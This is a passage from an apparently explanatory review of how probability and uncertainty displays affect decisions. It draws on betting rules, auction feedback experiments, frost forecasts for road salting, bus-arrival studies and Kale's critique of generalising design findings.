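Optional advice may also miss the people it would affect most. Of 29,451 people invited to the trial, 1,185 (4%) enrolled, and the people the researchers predicted would respond most were the least likely to enroll. The Chilean ministry avoided this problem by showing its warning automatically to everyone with a risky application.

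### A rule that turns a probability into a stake

Many decisions allow more than two actions, and a designer can attach a different action to each range of probabilities. Zimmerman, in *When it comes to probabilities, don’t trust your intuition*, a post on the US government site climate.gov, gives the example of betting on the Chicago Bulls basketball team. The bettor stakes nothing if the Bulls' chance of winning is below 50%, and more as the chance rises, up to $50. A winning bet earns a profit equal to the stake, so the average profit on each dollar is

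p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Under the rule, the stake is 20 cents at a 60% chance of winning and 60 cents at 80%. In Zimmerman's simulation of 1,000 seasons of 82 games each, following the rule earned more than $500 a season on average, even with imperfect estimates of the chances, while random stakes earned close to nothing. A bet can still make money on average after a fairly large error, such as estimating the chance at 80% when it is really 60%.

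A bettor who cared only about average profit would stake the full $50 whenever the chance exceeded 50%. Raising the stake gradually makes sense for someone who is risk averse, and Zimmerman describes such thresholds as "highly personal". The simulated bettors followed the rule every time, but real bettors might abandon it after a losing run. The simulation is therefore evidence for the rule, but it does not show how the rule affects people.

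### Train people and show what they missed

Training can teach people to use a display without improving the decisions it was meant to help. Sellers who practised with chance removed from the task did no better than untrained sellers once it was restored. Lessons in expected value had at most modest effects on gamblers. Feedback worked much better when Armantier and Treich showed bidders their true chances of winning at several bids. Kayongo and colleagues added an inferred cost to their feedback, but it made no reliable difference.

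These results may differ because the bidders in the successful experiment could see how other bids would have done. Kayongo and colleagues cite research showing that feedback affected bidding, especially when it made clear what payoffs people had missed. Their own sellers did not get this information, because an inferred cost doesn't show how much a better bid would have earned.

The designer also has to decide whether to show the payoff missed in one auction or on average. When the seller in the running example bids 105 and loses to a bid of 103, a bid of 102 would have earned 17. But bidding 102 every time is worth about 13.4 on average, less than the 13.8 from bidding 105. Feedback on single results could therefore lead the seller to bid too low. It would be better to tell the seller that a bid of 94 is worth 8.5 on average and a bid of 105 is worth 13.8. Go programs show players similar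 feedback, but nobody has tested such a message on the sellers.

### Leave out a display that adds little

A display is worth consulting only if it sometimes changes the best action. Suppose the chance of frost varies from 12% to 30% during the winter. An owner with a 10% threshold should salt every night, so even an accurate forecast has no value for this decision. An owner with a 20% threshold should check the forecast every night, because the best action varies.

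Bhatt and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often events happen, and still be useless. For example, a forecaster who gives the average chance of frost every night is calibrated but never helps anyone decide which nights to salt the roads.

A designer could offer a fixed rule instead of a display when the rule does nearly as well as perfect use of the display, as the best fixed time did in the bus experiment. Sellers in Kayongo and colleagues' study would also have done better with a fixed bid than they did with any of the displays. But nobody has tested whether people would follow such a rule.

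A fixed rule also has to suit the user and stay up to date. If the designer keeps the display, the reward for using it should be large enough to notice. A noticeable reward may be necessary, but the 35% incentive in the auctions shows that it isn't sufficient.

### Test against having no display

To find out whether a display is worth having, a designer can calculate the rational baseline or recruit a group of people who don't see the display. The group is useful even when the designer knows the baseline, because people could decide better with a display and still fall short of the baseline, as may have happened in Kayongo and colleagues' auctions.

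Weather researchers have more often included a comparison group. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* describes three experiments that compared road-salting decisions with and without uncertainty forecasts, over 120 trials. In such experiments, the comparison group usually still sees a forecast temperature, and people salt more often when that temperature is lower. The results therefore measure what the probability adds to an ordinary forecast, which is useful to forecasters who already publish one.

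Designers should also give participants as much practice as real users will have. In the power shut-off experiments, the researchers withheld the results of each decision to prevent learning, while the bus riders were shown the result each time and improved over 40 trials. A display for people who will choose a school only once needs to help on the first attempt.

A tool that succeeds in laboratory tests may still not be used at work. Bhatt and colleagues discuss a machine-learning tool that performed well in the laboratory, but clinicians rejected it because they saw little need for it and didn't trust its output. The researchers recommend treating published findings about displays as hypotheses to test with the people who will use the displays.

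### Why results may not transfer

Kale argues that researchers generalise too readily from one decision to another. Many assume that reading a chart is a separate skill, so a format that helps people read bus arrival times will help with any similar distribution. Kale calls this "optimistic atomicity". Others describe a setting in detail but don't say which details matter, which Kale calls "cautious indeterminacy".

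Kale's objection starts from the expected-utility formula. The utility function determines which differences between states affect the choice, and therefore what the reader needs to see in the display.

Payoffs determine an owner's threshold for acting, and therefore which probabilities the owner needs to tell apart. An owner with a 10% threshold needs to distinguish an 8% chance of frost from a 12% chance, while an owner with a 50% threshold needs to distinguish 48% from 52%. Dotplots are easiest to count at the edges, where there are few dots, so they may suit the first owner better than the second. An experiment with only one set of payoffs could not detect this difference.

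Results may also not apply when people have different actions available. Kale compares three studies in which people decided whether to buy something, chose among five options, or named a price. All three decisions depended on the value of an action, but naming a price requires a more exact estimate than saying yes or no. Researchers often leave out the option of doing nothing, even though doing nothing can be wise when information is poor.

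Whether a display helps also depends on how many people act on it and who chooses the evidence it shows. If many taxi drivers see the same map of demand and all head for the busiest area, that area stops being the best place to go. In Kale's example of a school system, a district leader recommends a curriculum and gives a head teacher evidence about it, which the leader may have chosen to serve their own goals. Showing consequences clearly would then help the leader persuade the head teacher, but not necessarily help the head teacher choose well.

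Kale's paper makes its argument without an experiment, but the bus results are consistent with it. In Wu and colleagues' reanalysis, the sentence that worked best in two scenarios was not the best in the third, although the app was the same. Rules that name a format, such as "use dotplots" or "show a 50% interval", are therefore the least likely to apply everywhere. A rule such as "show the consequences of each action for this person" is more likely to, because the designer has to work out the consequences again for each decision. The favourable results from auctions and health insurance support this rule, but in both cases researchers could express the consequences in money. A patient choosing between a longer life and fewer side effects has no common scale for comparing them.

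Kale wants journal reviewers to stop demanding lists of general design recommendations. Kale also wants researchers to find out what people value before they design a display, which few have done. One exception Kale cites is Fernandes and colleagues, who based the payoffs in their bus experiment on a small survey of riders.
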